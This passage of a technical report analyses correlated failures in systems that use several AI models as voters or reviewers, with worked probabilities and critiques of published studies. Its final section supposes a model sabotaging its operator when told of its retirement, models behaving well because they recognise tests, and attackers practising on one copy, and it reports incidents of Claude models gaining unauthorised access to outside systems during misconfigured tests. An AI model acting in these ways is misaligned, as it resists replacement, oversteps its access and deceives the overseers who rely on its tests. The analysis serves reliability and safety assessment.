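| Share that never failed | 56% | 68% |
| Failures of the worst 1% | 6,004 or more | 419 |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

The vote cut average failures by two thirds even though the programs shared so many failures. The published counts are consistent with 18 of the programs failing on the same 419 inputs. A randomly chosen group of three has a 31% chance of including at least two of those 18, and it then fails on all 419. Nearly all other groups never fail, so the average is 0.31 × 419, or about 131.

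Most of the shared failures come from one geometric mistake. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many calculate the circle that passes through all three points. When the points form a long, thin triangle, a smaller circle can contain them. Voting corrects a mistake that only one member of a group makes, which is why no group of three failed more than 419 times, but it can't correct this mistake when two members make it.

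A single bad program accounts for much of the benefit of using groups of three. It failed 10,469 times, which contributes 218 to the single-program average of 387 failures. Without it, single programs would average 173 failures and groups of three about 123, a reduction of less than a third. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, groups of three would have averaged less than one failure in the million tests.

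A company that knew which programs were faultless could use one of them and would not need a vote. But the 200 entry tests would have a 92% chance of missing a fault that affects 419 inputs in a million. A company that had run only those tests would have a 56% chance of picking a faultless program and a 68% chance of picking a faultless group of three. Using different programs therefore reduced the risk of a bad choice, though longer testing would have made this benefit smaller.

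The experiment's specification also does not make clear how to measure one of the angles, and some programs measured it differently from the reference program. No choice of model would remove this ambiguity. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues more generally that using several models helps with faults the specification can reveal but not with faults in the specification itself. For example, if a company's security policy doesn't mention a type of flaw, AI reviewers from three developers may all follow the policy and let the flaw through.

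### Demands on which every model fails

Chen's largest test is the best evidence on how much using different models can reduce shared failures. It covers 67 models from 21 developers, including the strongest models of mid-2026, and 330 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500. All 67 models failed on 17 problems, an all-fail rate of 5.2%.

Chen compared this with a prediction from the correlations between pairs of models. The prediction assumes that one underlying difficulty score links all the models' failures and that extreme scores are rare, as in a bell curve. It gave an all-fail rate of 2.1%, or 2.3% with a separate correlation for each pair. Both versions are accurate for two models but fall further below the measured rate as the group grows, because pairwise correlations can't determine how often a whole group fails (see the section on large groups).

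With only 17 events, the all-fail rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. Some of the 17 may also come from mistakes in the answer key or the grading, so a tester should read each of the 17 demands before treating it as a common-cause failure.

Even so, other tests have also found problems that every model failed. In a smaller test by Chen, all 18 models failed the same five of 63 hard programming problems. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong. That rate, about 1.3%, is lower, perhaps because the questions were multiple-choice and at least one model will often guess correctly.

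Chen tested this effect of the question format. In a set of multiple-choice science questions, at least one model answered each question correctly. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of these questions, there were ten that every model got wrong. Code reviewers that only approve or reject a change also have a good chance of being right by luck. Requiring each reviewer to name the flaw would give a better measure of how often they all miss it.

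The all-fail rate limits the credit for any system that selects one of its members' answers. The best single model failed on 16.4% of the MATH-500 problems, while all 67 models failed on 5.2%. Selecting among their answers could therefore reduce the failure rate by a factor of about three at most, and only if the system always recognised a correct answer. In a related test with 15 models, Chen tried four methods of choosing the right model for each question. The best achieved 9% of the possible improvement, which was within the range of chance.

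### Comparing a group with its best member

Using different models can lower β and still make the system worse. If a company replaces two copies of its best reviewer with two weaker models, failures will overlap less but happen more often. The relevant comparison is therefore between the group and its best single member.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) made this comparison with nine models from seven developers. In the first two tests, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose which of two explanations fits a pair of observations. In each case the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The last row of the table comes from the study of generated programs.

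| Test | Group | Majority vote fails | Best single model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Nine models | 28.0% | 28.2% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Nine models | 22.3% | 15.8% |
| Choice of explanation | Nine models | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| Programming problems | Most reliable pair of models | 3% | 2% |

On the first test, the average correlation between pairs of the nine models was 0.39, which makes their nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. Kohli also tried methods that give more weight to better models, but even with access to the correct answers, they closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual vote and a vote among independent models.

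The table slightly favors the best single model over the groups. Kohli picked that model using the same items that measured its accuracy, so luck probably raised its score. With 1,000 items, luck could account for a difference of a point or two, but not for the 6.5 points on the second test.

In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts beat every single model at checking product descriptions for an online shop. The panel agreed with the reference labels 95% of the time, while the accuracy of the model families ranged from 76% to 93%. However, the comparison favored the panel over the single models, because 89% of the reference labels had become final without human review on the basis of the panel's agreement.

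The reliability of unanimous verdicts also differed between the two studies. Kohli's nine models were still wrong 9% of the time when they all agreed, but an expert who reviewed 100 of the cases where all 21 of *SynthAVE*'s judges agreed found no mistakes. *SynthAVE*'s product questions had clearer answers than Kohli's sentence pairs, which people often disagree about. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends treating agreement between agents as something to test, and these results suggest testing it separately for each kind of task.

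Combining different models is most likely to help when they are similarly accurate. Chen formed all 455 groups of three from the 15 models. On average, a group's majority vote was less accurate than its best member, by two points on an easier set of questions and ten on a harder one. When Chen used only models of similar accuracy, three answers from different models beat three answers from the best model by 2.7 points on average. The advantage ranged from one to five points depending on how Chen divided the data. The two-point advantage on MATH-500 could have been due to chance.

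### When a weaker but different model helps

Whether a weaker model is worth adding depends on how the system combines the verdicts. Suppose a company takes the majority verdict of its best reviewer, A, and two weaker models, B and C. The majority differs from A only when B and C both disagree with A. Suppose that out of 10,000 software changes, B and C are both right on 200 that A gets wrong and both wrong on 250 that A gets right. The vote then makes 50 more mistakes than A alone. The company can count both kinds of disagreement without estimating β or ρ.

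A weaker model is more useful when any one reviewer can block a change, because a flaw then gets through only if every reviewer misses it. Suppose A misses 10% of flaws, and the company can add either a second copy of A or a different model that misses 20%. The table uses Chen's correlations of 0.80 for the same model and 0.42 for different models.

| Second reviewer | Misses on its own | Correlation with A | Both miss |
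|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy of A | 10% | 0.80 | 8.2% |
| A weaker, different model | 20% | 0.42 | 7.0% |
| A simple code scanner | 70% | 0 | 7.0% |

The weaker model is the better second reviewer even though it misses twice as many flaws, and it would remain better until its miss rate reached about 26%. A code scanner that misses 70% of flaws would do just as well if its misses were independent of A's. Assuming independence is optimistic, since a subtle flaw may be hard for both to catch, but the example shows why Gradient Institute recommends adding rule-based checks and human review. Each of these additions also produces more false alarms, because the new reviewer objects to harmless changes that A would have approved.

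In the study of generated programs, GPT-OSS wrote fully correct programs 80% of the time and Gemini-2.0-flash 45% of the time, yet their failures overlapped less than those of any other pair. Votes of three programs from these two models achieved 59% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, the most for any pair with votes of three. But that improvement is measured against the average member of the group, and no combination of models in the study was more reliable than GPT-OSS alone.

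Using different models can make the system less safe if a single failure is enough to cause the harm, as when every instance holds the same password. An attacker who sends every instance the same malicious text then needs it to work on only one of the models.

### A procedure for giving credit

For systems in which instances back one another up, the following procedure avoids giving credit for differences that don't reduce failures:

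1. Start with no credit, and assume that the group fails as often as the best single model.
2. Choose the best single model and the candidate groups on one set of demands.
3. Run them all on a second set that resembles the system's real work, and apply the voting rule the system will use.
4. Count how often the group fails, and how often the best model and a group of its copies fail on the same demands.
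5. Credit only the lower end of the range for the measured reduction.

The second set of requirements prevents the company from giving credit for a lucky test result. With 15 models there are 455 possible groups of three, and the group that scores best in one test will usually do worse in the next.

Suppose the company runs the second set on 5,000 software changes. The best model is wrong on 250 of them (5.0%). A vote of three copies of that model is wrong on 195 (3.9%), and a vote that includes two other models is wrong on 160 (3.2%). The mixed group corrects 130 of the best model's mistakes but adds 40 of its own, a net reduction of 1.8 percentage points. The 95% range for this reduction is 1.3 to 2.3 points, so the company should credit 1.3 points and assume that the group fails on 3.7% of changes.

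Three copies of the best model would also have reduced the failures, so not all of that credit is due to diversity. Suppose the mixed group is right on 75 changes that the copies get wrong, and wrong on 40 that the copies get right. Its advantage over the copies is then 0.7 points, with a range of 0.3 to 1.1. Only 0.3 points can reliably be credited to the other models, which may not justify the cost of two more suppliers.

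The credit applies only to the kind of failure the company tested. A lower rate of ordinary mistakes doesn't show that the group is less likely to delete a database. For rare failures, the company can again rerun only the demands that failed, but on the second model. If it has 60 such demands and the second model handles all of them, the company can be 95% confident that the second model fails on less than 5% of the first model's failures. That would justify reducing the joint failure rate by at most a factor of 20.

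This test can mislead if the 60 demands are attacks designed for the first model. The second model may resist them only because they weren't designed for it. A fair test would also search for attacks on the second model and for attacks that work on both.

Any change to the models or prompts ends the credit until someone repeats the test. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* calls for a new measurement whenever a model is updated, and Yu and colleagues call for one whenever the prompt or the demands change. To estimate ρ, Yu and colleagues recommend at least 50 demands with four runs each. That minimum is enough to decide how many samples to draw, but far too small to support a claim about safety. At a failure rate of 5%, it would yield only about ten failed runs, concentrated on a few demands.

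## Calculating the failure probability of the whole system

Suppose three AI reviewers with the same weights each give a wrong verdict on 5% of software changes, and a program called the voter takes the majority. If β is 0.5, a shared cause makes all three fail on 2.5% of changes. Each reviewer also fails separately on about 2.5%, and two or more of these separate failures coincide on about 0.2%. The majority is therefore wrong on about 2.7% of changes.

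The voter can fail too, for example by losing a verdict or counting one twice. If it fails on a fraction V of changes and the majority is wrong on a fraction M, then:

System failure probability = V + (1 − V) × M

| β | Perfect voter | Voter fails on 0.1% | Voter fails on 1% | Voter fails on 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 5.7% |
| 0.5 | 2.7% | 2.8% | 3.7% | 7.6% |
| 0.9 | 4.5% | 4.6% | 5.5% | 9.3% |
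| 1 | 5.0% | 5.1% | 6.0% | 9.8% |

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) prove in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that the top row requires the per-demand failure rate θ to be the same on practically every demand. Most tasks can't meet this condition.

A higher β also means the voter must be more reliable. One reviewer alone fails on 5% of changes, so voting is worthwhile only if the whole system fails on fewer. With independent failures, the voter can fail on up to 4.3% of changes before the benefit disappears. This limit falls to 2.4% at β = 0.5 and 0.5% at β = 0.9.

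β has less effect on the system's failure probability when instances fail often. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe three workers that each fail on 39% of missions. A majority fails on 34% of missions if the workers fail independently (β = 0) and on 39% if they always fail together (β = 1). For the reviewers, the same change in β multiplies the failure rate by seven.

### Adding the causes that tests leave out

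A real estimate would use measured joint failures instead of a single β and add any causes absent from the test. Suppose the reviewers have the failure pattern from the section on large groups, with a within-demand correlation ρ of 0.4, so the majority is wrong on 3.9% of changes. That test ran with working tools and a sound model version. In live use, the code scanner crashes on 0.4% of changes and a bad model update is active for 0.8%. The analyst assumes that either problem makes every verdict wrong.

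| Cause | One reviewer | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts in normal conditions | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| Scanner crash | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Bad model update | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Voter failure | – | 0.1% |
| Total | 6.1% | 5.1% |

The totals are slightly below the sums because two causes can occur on the same change. Voting improves only the first line, so adding two reviewers reduces the total by about a sixth. Assuming that the wrong verdicts were independent would have given a total of 2.0%.

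The company can also use the breakdown to decide what to fix. Going from three reviewers to eleven would cut the first line from 3.9% to 3.2%. If the company instead updated one reviewer at a time and caught a bad update before it reached the second, only one reviewer would be wrong on every change during the fault. The vote would then fail when at least one of the other two was also wrong, which happens on 7.9% of changes. That would cut the update's contribution from 0.8% to about 0.06%, a slightly larger reduction than from adding eight reviewers.

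*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* gives the different formula needed for a writer and a checker. Suppose the writer makes an error on 5% of tasks and the checker catches 80% of errors, except those whose cause it shares with the writer. If half the errors have a shared cause, the checker catches 40% of all errors. Errors then get through on 3% of tasks, and the writer tries again on the other 2%. If the second attempt fails 5% of the time, like any first attempt, the system fails on 3.1% of tasks. But an instance of the same model is more likely to fail on a task it has already failed. If the second attempt fails 43% of the time, the rate that applies to a pair of the reviewers, the system fails on 3.9% of tasks. With no shared causes and a 5% failure rate on second attempts, it would fail on 1.2%.

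### Choosing the voting rule and the number of voters

Correlated failures can change which voting rule is best, according to *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026). For example, suppose each reviewer misses 10% of flaws and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless changes. Flaws occur in 2% of changes, and a missed flaw costs the company as much as 100 wrongly blocked changes. The table shows the results for 10,000 changes, with the cost measured in wrongly blocked changes. The correlated rows use the Beta distribution from the section on large groups.

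| Failures | Objections needed to block | Flaws missed | Harmless changes blocked | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | One | 0.2 | 1,398 | 1,418 |
| Independent | Two | 5.6 | 71 | 631 |
| ρ = 0.4 | One | 5.7 | 963 | 1,528 |
| ρ = 0.4 | Two | 16.3 | 382 | 2,012 |

An analyst who assumed independence would choose the majority rule and expect a cost of 631. The actual cost would be 2,012, about a third more than under a rule that lets any single reviewer block a change. The correlation ρ may also differ between flawed and harmless changes, so the company should measure it separately for each.

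Adding voters can make the system less reliable. Suppose θ, the probability that a reviewer fails on a given change, is 0.6 on 5% of changes, 0.15 on another 20%, and zero on the rest. One reviewer fails on 6% of changes, a majority of three on 4.5%, a majority of eleven on 3.8% and a majority of 101 on 4.9%. Voting soon removes nearly all the errors on changes where θ is 0.15, and after that extra votes only add errors on changes where θ is 0.6. *Selecting a number of voters for a voting ensemble* (Bax, 2021) proves that any odd number of voters can be the best one, depending on how the failures are distributed.

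### Three models reading chemical hazard pages

*More Agents, More Reliable?* applies this kind of calculation to a working system. The system finds a chemical's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website, and an agent reads images of the page and returns the hazard codes listed there. The researchers tested three models as the reading agent: GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that companies can run on their own machines. Each model read the saved pages of nine substances ten times. An answer was correct only if its codes matched the agency's list exactly. The voter kept each code that at least two models reported.

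The researchers excluded three of the 270 calls because they failed for technical reasons. To combine the results, they assumed that 20% of real requests concern substances with one hazard code and 80% concern substances with several.

| System | Failures, one code | Failures, several codes | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.05–3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 8.2–12.6% |
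| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 33.9–37.7% |
| Majority vote, calculated | – | – | 3.6–6.2% |
| Majority vote, observed | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 1.2–5.0% |

The calculated range for the vote uses only the three models' separate results. It assumes that the models fail independently and that the voter fails on 0.1% of requests. The vote was much better than the weakest model but did not clearly beat the best one. At the upper ends of the ranges, a user would have an even chance of at least one failure within 11 requests to the voting system, compared with 19 requests to GPT-5-mini alone.

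These ranges show how the estimates vary with the researchers' starting assumptions. They are too narrow because they leave out sampling error and treat ten readings of one page as ten separate pieces of evidence. When the researchers counted each substance once, the range for GPT-5-mini widened to 0.4–33.5% and the calculated range for the vote to 4.8–40.7%. Nine substances are too few to show which system is better.

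The researchers then varied the shared fraction and the voter's failure rate. Their version of the beta factor treats a fraction of the strongest model's failure probability as the probability that all three models fail together. It then adjusts the independent failure probabilities so that each model's total stays correct. This avoids the error from adding overlapping events, which is described in the section on the three models.

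| Shared fraction | Perfect voter | Voter fails on 0.1% | Voter fails on 1% | Voter fails on 5% | Voter fails on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5–6.1% | 3.6–6.2% | 4.4–7.1% | 8.3–10.8% | 13.1–15.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.5–6.5% | 3.6–6.6% | 4.5–7.5% | 8.3–11.2% | 13.1–15.9% |
| 1 | 3.5–7.1% | 3.6–7.2% | 4.5–8.1% | 8.3–11.8% | 13.1–16.4% |

The voter's failure rate matters far more here than the shared fraction. A voter that fails on 5% of requests would remove most of the advantage over Gemini, the middle model.

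The shared fraction has little effect because GPT-5-mini rarely fails. The three models can't all fail together more often than GPT-5-mini fails, so even a fraction of 1 adds at most a few percentage points. Nearly all of the 3.5% at the lower end comes from the two weaker models outvoting GPT-5-mini. On substances with several codes, the weaker models' lowest estimated failure rates are 10.2% and 42.3%. Their product is 4.3%, and 80% of that is 3.5%.

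This version of the beta factor can't represent a cause that affects only the two weaker models, which could do the most damage in this system. Gemini's seven failures were all on one substance, while Qwen failed on every reading of three others. If the two models failed independently, we would expect both to fail on about three readings, but there were none. If Gemini's difficult substance had been one of Qwen's three, which had a 3 in 7 chance, the vote would have failed on about seven readings.

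The failure probability of a system of identical instances is not capped at such a low level. Three copies of Gemini, each failing on 10.1% of the substances with several codes, would produce a wrong majority on 2.9% of them if they failed independently and on 10.1% if they always failed together. The shared fraction therefore matters a great deal in a system built from copies of one model, even though it has little effect in the sensitivity table.

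The vote's only observed failure occurred in a case the calculation left out. A call to Gemini failed, and the voter then required the other two models to agree. One of them omitted a code, so the final answer lacked it. A system calculation therefore needs to account separately for what the voter does when a verdict is missing.

### The Six Sigma Agent's correlation tolerance

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about a similar voting system, that even very strong correlation is harmless. The system breaks a job into small actions, has at least five instances attempt each one, and chooses an answer from the largest group of similar answers. Its target is 3.4 failures per million actions, a quality standard from manufacturing. The paper states that eleven instances, each with a 5% failure rate, can meet this target at a correlation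 of up to about 0.99.

The paper's own formula contradicts this. It puts the system's failure rate at no more than:

(1 − ρ) × P + ρ × Q_t

Here P is the vote's failure rate if the instances were independent. At ρ = 0.99 and Q_t = 5%, the second term alone is 4.95%, so the system would fail on about 5% of actions, roughly 15,000 times the target.

To meet a target T, the correlation can be at most (T − P)/(Q_t − P). Because of an algebra mistake, the paper instead gives (Q_t − T)/(Q_t − P), which equals one minus the correct answer. With eleven instances, P is 5.8 per million, so the system misses the target even with no correlation. With thirteen instances, P is 1.0 per million and the correlation can be at most 0.00005. Even with an unlimited number of instances, the correlation could be at most about 0.00007.

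Patel and colleagues report correlations of 0.42 for their basic setup, 0.18 with varied temperatures and about 0.08 with different model families. These correlations would produce failure rates of about 2.1%, 0.9% and 0.4%, according to their formula. The last rate is still more than a thousand times the target.

The formula can also underestimate the system's failure probability. It assumes that the instances either all copy one result or are completely independent, but other failure patterns with the same correlation can make system failure more likely, as the section on large groups showed.

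The reported 3.4 failures per million is a calculated rate, not a count of observed failures. According to the paper's appendix, its failure rates follow directly from the binomial formula, which assumes independence. For thirteen instances, however, that formula gives 1.0 per million, not 3.4. To show by testing, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 3.4 per million, a company would need about 880,000 actions without a failure.

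The system doesn't always use thirteen instances. It starts with five and adds more only if no answer has at least 60% of the votes. Four or more of five independent instances are wrong on about 30 actions per million. If their wrong answers match, the system accepts the answer, so it misses the target even when instances fail independently. Correlation makes this worse, because the system doesn't add instances when enough of the first five agree on a wrong answer.

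A language model also makes the final choice within the winning group, but the calculation doesn't include its failure rate. If it failed on one action in 100,000, that alone would make the system miss the target. If it had the same weights as some of the voters, it might also share their mistakes. The formula V + (1 − V) × M would then need this model's failure rate on the actions where the majority is right, which may be lower than its overall rate. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoided this problem by using ordinary code to count votes, and they note that their analysis doesn't cover a language model in that role.

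### The worst case for a vote

Setting β to 1 gives the failure rate of a single instance, but a vote fails more often than that if failures always come in pairs, as shown in the section on the three models. If three reviewers each fail on 5% of changes, and always in pairs, the vote fails on 7.5%.

Bax extends this to larger groups. A group of m instances averages m × Q_t failures per demand, and each wrong majority requires at least (m + 1)/2 failures. The vote therefore can't fail on more than a fraction 2m × Q_t/(m + 1) of demands. This limit approaches twice the failure rate of a single instance as the group grows.

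When three copies of one model answer separately and the majority decides, the vote's failure rate is at most 1.125 times that of a single copy. This limit follows from a formula in *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026), which averages the chance of a wrong majority, 3θ² − 2θ³, over all demands, where θ is the chance that a copy fails on a given demand. Dividing 3θ² − 2θ³ by θ gives 3θ − 2θ², which is greatest at θ = 0.75. In the worst case for the reviewers, θ is therefore 0.75 on 6.7% of changes and zero on the rest, so a single reviewer fails on 5% of changes and the vote fails on 5.6%.

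| Instances, each failing on 5% | Highest failure rate of the vote, any pattern | Highest failure rate, identical copies that answer separately |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 8.3% | 6.0% |
| 11 | 9.2% | 6.6% |
| No limit | 10% | 10% |

The first column of limits applies when instances debate, pass work to one another or use different models. The second column gives the safe figure for three copies whose correlation nobody has measured.

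*The One-Pixel of Reasoning* also divides the vote's failure rate into parts. For the reviewers with ρ = 0.4, independent failures account for 0.7 percentage points and the variation in θ adds 5.1. The skew in θ subtracts 2.0, because most failures fall on a few very hard changes. The total, calculated before rounding, is the 3.9% given earlier. Dependence can also lower the vote's failure rate. If each reviewer failed on 75% of changes, the majority would be wrong on 84% of changes if the reviewers were independent, but on only 75% if they always failed together.

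### Bounds from measured failures

Tests of pairs rule out many of these patterns, but they don't determine how often a vote fails. In *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues list all 28 ways in which three classifiers, each right on six of ten items, can overlap. The majority is right on four to nine items, depending on the overlap. In three of the 28 cases, any two classifiers are both right on four items, both wrong on two and split on the other four, but the majority is right on four items in one case, six in another and eight in the third.

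Pair tests can still be used to calculate a range for the vote's failure rate. Suppose every pair of reviewers fails together on 2.15% of changes, and let t be the unknown rate at which all three fail. Adding the rates for the three pairs gives 6.45%, but this counts each triple failure three times, so the vote fails on 6.45% − 2t of changes. Since t must lie between zero and 2.15%, the vote fails on between 2.15% and 6.45% of changes.

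The table shows how the range narrows as the analyst learns more. Two rows also rely on the fact that identical copies have the same θ. The range based on both this fact and pair data comes from Liu's formulas in the section on repeated runs.

| What the analyst knows | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|
| Each reviewer fails on 5% | 0–7.5% |
| The same, and they are identical copies that answer separately | 0.7–5.6% |
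| Each fails on 5% and each pair on 2.15% | 2.15–6.45% |
| The same, and they are identical copies that answer separately | 2.3–4.6% |
| Each fails on 5%, each pair on 2.15% and all three on 1.27% | 3.9% |

These figures treat the measured rates as exact. Bhardwaj and colleagues account for sampling error with a "certificate", a guaranteed minimum for how often all the agents in a group succeed together. Without joint measurements, this minimum is often too low to be useful. For example, if four agents each succeed 75% of the time, their failures could never overlap, so one agent would fail every time and the guaranteed minimum is zero.

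The certificate takes four steps:

1. List every pattern of success and failure. Four agents have 16.
2. Measure how often each agent succeeds, how often each pair does and, if possible, how often each group of three does.
3. Put a range around each measurement, wide enough that all the ranges are correct together with 95% confidence.
4. Have a computer search for the probabilities of the 16 patterns that fit every range and make it as rare as possible for all four agents to succeed.

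The true probabilities fall within all the ranges in at least 95% of tests, so the true success rate can be below the certified minimum in at most 5% of tests. The method requires no assumption about correlation, but the missions must be independent samples of the system's real work. The same search can find the highest failure rate for a vote.

In a test of four instances of mistral-small-24b on 717 missions, all four succeeded on 53.3%. The certified minimum for this rate was 24.6% using single agents and pairs, and adding groups of three raised it to 41.2%. Most of the remaining gap to 53.3% comes from sampling error. If the measured rates had been exact, the pairs would have put the rate between 50.8% and 55.7%, and the groups of three would have narrowed it to between 52.7% and 53.4%.

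A direct count is better when all four agents have run on the same missions, as they had here. It gives a minimum of about 50%. The certificate is useful when a company has tested its agents in groups of two or three but never all together. The number of patterns doubles with each extra agent, so the method works for small groups but can't handle fifty agents at once.

### Why a fitted model can be worse with more data

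Fitting a standard correlation model to the pair data gives a single estimate instead of a wide range, but that estimate can be too high. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated two versions of a system of three agents that each succeed 60% of the time, with exactly the same success rates for single agents and pairs in both versions. In one, the failures followed a common bell-curve model, and all three agents succeeded on 39.2% of missions. In the other, which the researchers chose as the worst case, all three succeeded on only 33.0%.

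For each version, they fitted the bell-curve model to simulated test results and calculated a lower bound that should be below the true success rate 95% of the time. They repeated this 200 times for each number of missions.

| Missions per test | Minimum was correct, bell-curve version | Minimum was correct, worst-case version |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 95% | 36% |
| 500 | 96% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 3% |
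| 2,000 | 94% | 1% |

More data made the wrong model's claim less reliable. With 250 missions, the margin for sampling error was sometimes wide enough to include the true value of 33.0%. With 2,000, the estimate settled close to 39.2% with a small margin, so the minimum was almost always above the true value. The analyst could not have detected the error from the pair data, which are the same for both versions. The certificate was correct in all 1,600 simulated tests.

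The researchers found the 1% by looking for the worst case, so it doesn't estimate how often fitted models mislead people in practice. Identical copies that answer separately couldn't produce that case. In it, 40% of missions have exactly one failure and none have exactly two, which is impossible if all three agents share the same θ on each mission. For identical copies with the same pair data, all three must succeed on between 36.1% and 42.0% of missions. The bell-curve model could therefore still be about three percentage points too high, and enough data would again produce a confident but false minimum. A third run on each mission would settle whether the model is too high.

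### Checking the claim in live use

A company that watches its system's results and stops testing when they look good can overestimate the system's reliability, because an ordinary 95% confidence limit is valid only if the number of tests was chosen in advance. Bhardwaj and colleagues offer a rule that lets the company check after every test. For example, to show that a system succeeds more than 80% of the time, the company starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.125 after each success and by 0.5 after each failure. It makes the claim if the score reaches 20, which would happen after 26 successes with no failures.

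If the system's chance of success never exceeds 80%, whatever happened on earlier missions, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The score reached 20 in 4.7% of 8,000 simulated series of 500 missions each. The rule scores only the whole system's result, so it requires no assumption about how the instances' failures are correlated.

Once the score reaches 20, the claim stands regardless of later failures. In one check, the software kept a certificate in force through 340 consecutive failures. The company therefore has to reset the score to 1 whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the kind of work.

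The rule also requires many tests to rule out rare failures. Even with the best possible multipliers, supporting a claim that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100,000 would take about 300,000 successes in a row.

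## Checking whether the models fit misaligned or coordinated behaviour

The calculations so far assume that demands arrive at random, that each instance fails on a stable share of them, and that failures are accidental. These assumptions suit a code reviewer that overlooks a flaw, but are less suitable for a misaligned model, which pursues aims its developer did not intend. They are also doubtful when an attacker has studied the instances or when the instances influence one another. In several of these cases, setting β to 1, normally the cautious choice for a voting group, underestimates the failure rate.

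### A disposition that every copy shares

Suppose there is a 2% chance that training left a harmful disposition in a model's weights, so that the model will sabotage its operator's systems if a certain public event occurs, such as an announcement that the developer will retire the model. Every instance would learn of the event, which has a 10% chance of happening in any one year. The chance of sabotage in the first year is 2% × 10% = 0.2%. Ten million copies could do far more damage than ten, but the chance of sabotage is the same for both, because either every copy has the disposition or none does.

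| How the analyst models the sabotage | Chance in a year, 10 instances | Chance in a year, 10 million instances |
|---|---|---|
| One public event triggers every copy | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Each instance has a one in a million chance of meeting the condition | 0.00002% | 2.0% |
| Each instance independently has a 0.2% chance of sabotage | 2.0% | practically 100% |

The second row describes a condition that instances encounter separately, such as a rare combination of files. Adding instances makes it more likely that at least one will encounter the condition, but the chance of sabotage still can't exceed 2%. The third row treats an uncertain fact about the weights as a failure rate for each instance, which is wrong at both sizes.

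A constant failure rate also doesn't capture how the risk changes over time. If the company keeps the same weights for ten years, the total chance of sabotage is 2% × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or 1.3%, and it never passes 2% however long the company keeps them. A constant rate of 0.2% a year gives 2.0% after ten years and 18% after a hundred. The constant rate would be right if the company replaced the model every year and each new model had its own independent 2% chance of the disposition. Successive models from one developer probably aren't independent in this way, since their training has much in common.

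Millions of clean test runs may barely change the 2% chance that the disposition exists, because a run in which the condition doesn't arise looks the same either way. If the condition arises on one test run in ten million, a million clean runs lower the chance only from 2% to 1.8%. If the condition never arises in testing, the chance stays at 2% after any number of runs. But if a model with the disposition would act on it 90% of the time, a single clean run that recreated the condition would lower the chance to 0.2%.

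The million clean runs put an upper limit on the failure rate for demands like those in the test, but that limit doesn't apply to a condition the test left out. Running the test on more copies doesn't help, because it would still cover only one set of weights, however many demands it effectively sampled.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The failures depended on the conditions of the cybersecurity tests in which they happened, all built by one outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

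Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about one in 120 million. But the first three came from a search of about 141,000 transcripts, chosen because Claude might have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test. The rate in that group was one in 47,000, about 2,500 times higher. Another company couldn't use either figure without knowing how often its own instances would meet similar conditions. The incidents aren't by themselves evidence of a harmful disposition, since Claude had been told in the tests that it couldn't reach anything outside the simulation.

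An estimate like the 2% has to come from arguments about the model, not from counts of failures. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe misalignment that is unknown and pervasive is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. It supports the claim with four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the training of the current models, and an assessment of their alignment.

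These four kinds of evidence could share a common-cause failure. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A model that behaved well because it recognised a test might make more than one of the four misleading. If each kind of evidence independently cut the odds of misalignment to a third, all four would cut them by a factor of 81. If one deception could defeat all four, the factor would be about three. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) for METR, an independent evaluator, assesses the argument using only the report itself, so it isn't a separate test of the models.

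The best representation is two events in the fault tree, "the disposition exists" and "the condition arises", joined by an AND gate above all the instances. Unlike a tendency to make ordinary mistakes, a disposition is either present or absent, so it can be its own event. Once both events have occurred, all the instances fail together, which a β of 1 describes correctly. But neither β nor a Q_t from clean test runs measures how often the two events occur.

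A bounding value is often enough in this case. If the analyst assumes that the condition is certain to arise, the chance of sabotage is 2% over the life of the weights, whatever the number of instances. A company that could tolerate 2% wouldn't need to study the condition. The bound doesn't help a company that needs a chance of one in 100,000, because it can only be as low as the evidence about training supports.

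### Demands that an attacker chooses

Q_t and ρ are averages over the demands a system normally receives, and an attacker doesn't send normal demands. Because every copy has the same weights, the attacker can practise on one copy and then use the same attack on the others.

This example uses the three reviewers with a failure rate of 5% and a ρ of 0.4, and assumes that θ follows a Beta distribution. The attacker has access to another copy of the model with the same prompt. The table shows how often the company's reviewers would then miss the flaw.

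| What the attacker submits | Majority of three is wrong | All three are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A random change | 3.9% | 1.3% |
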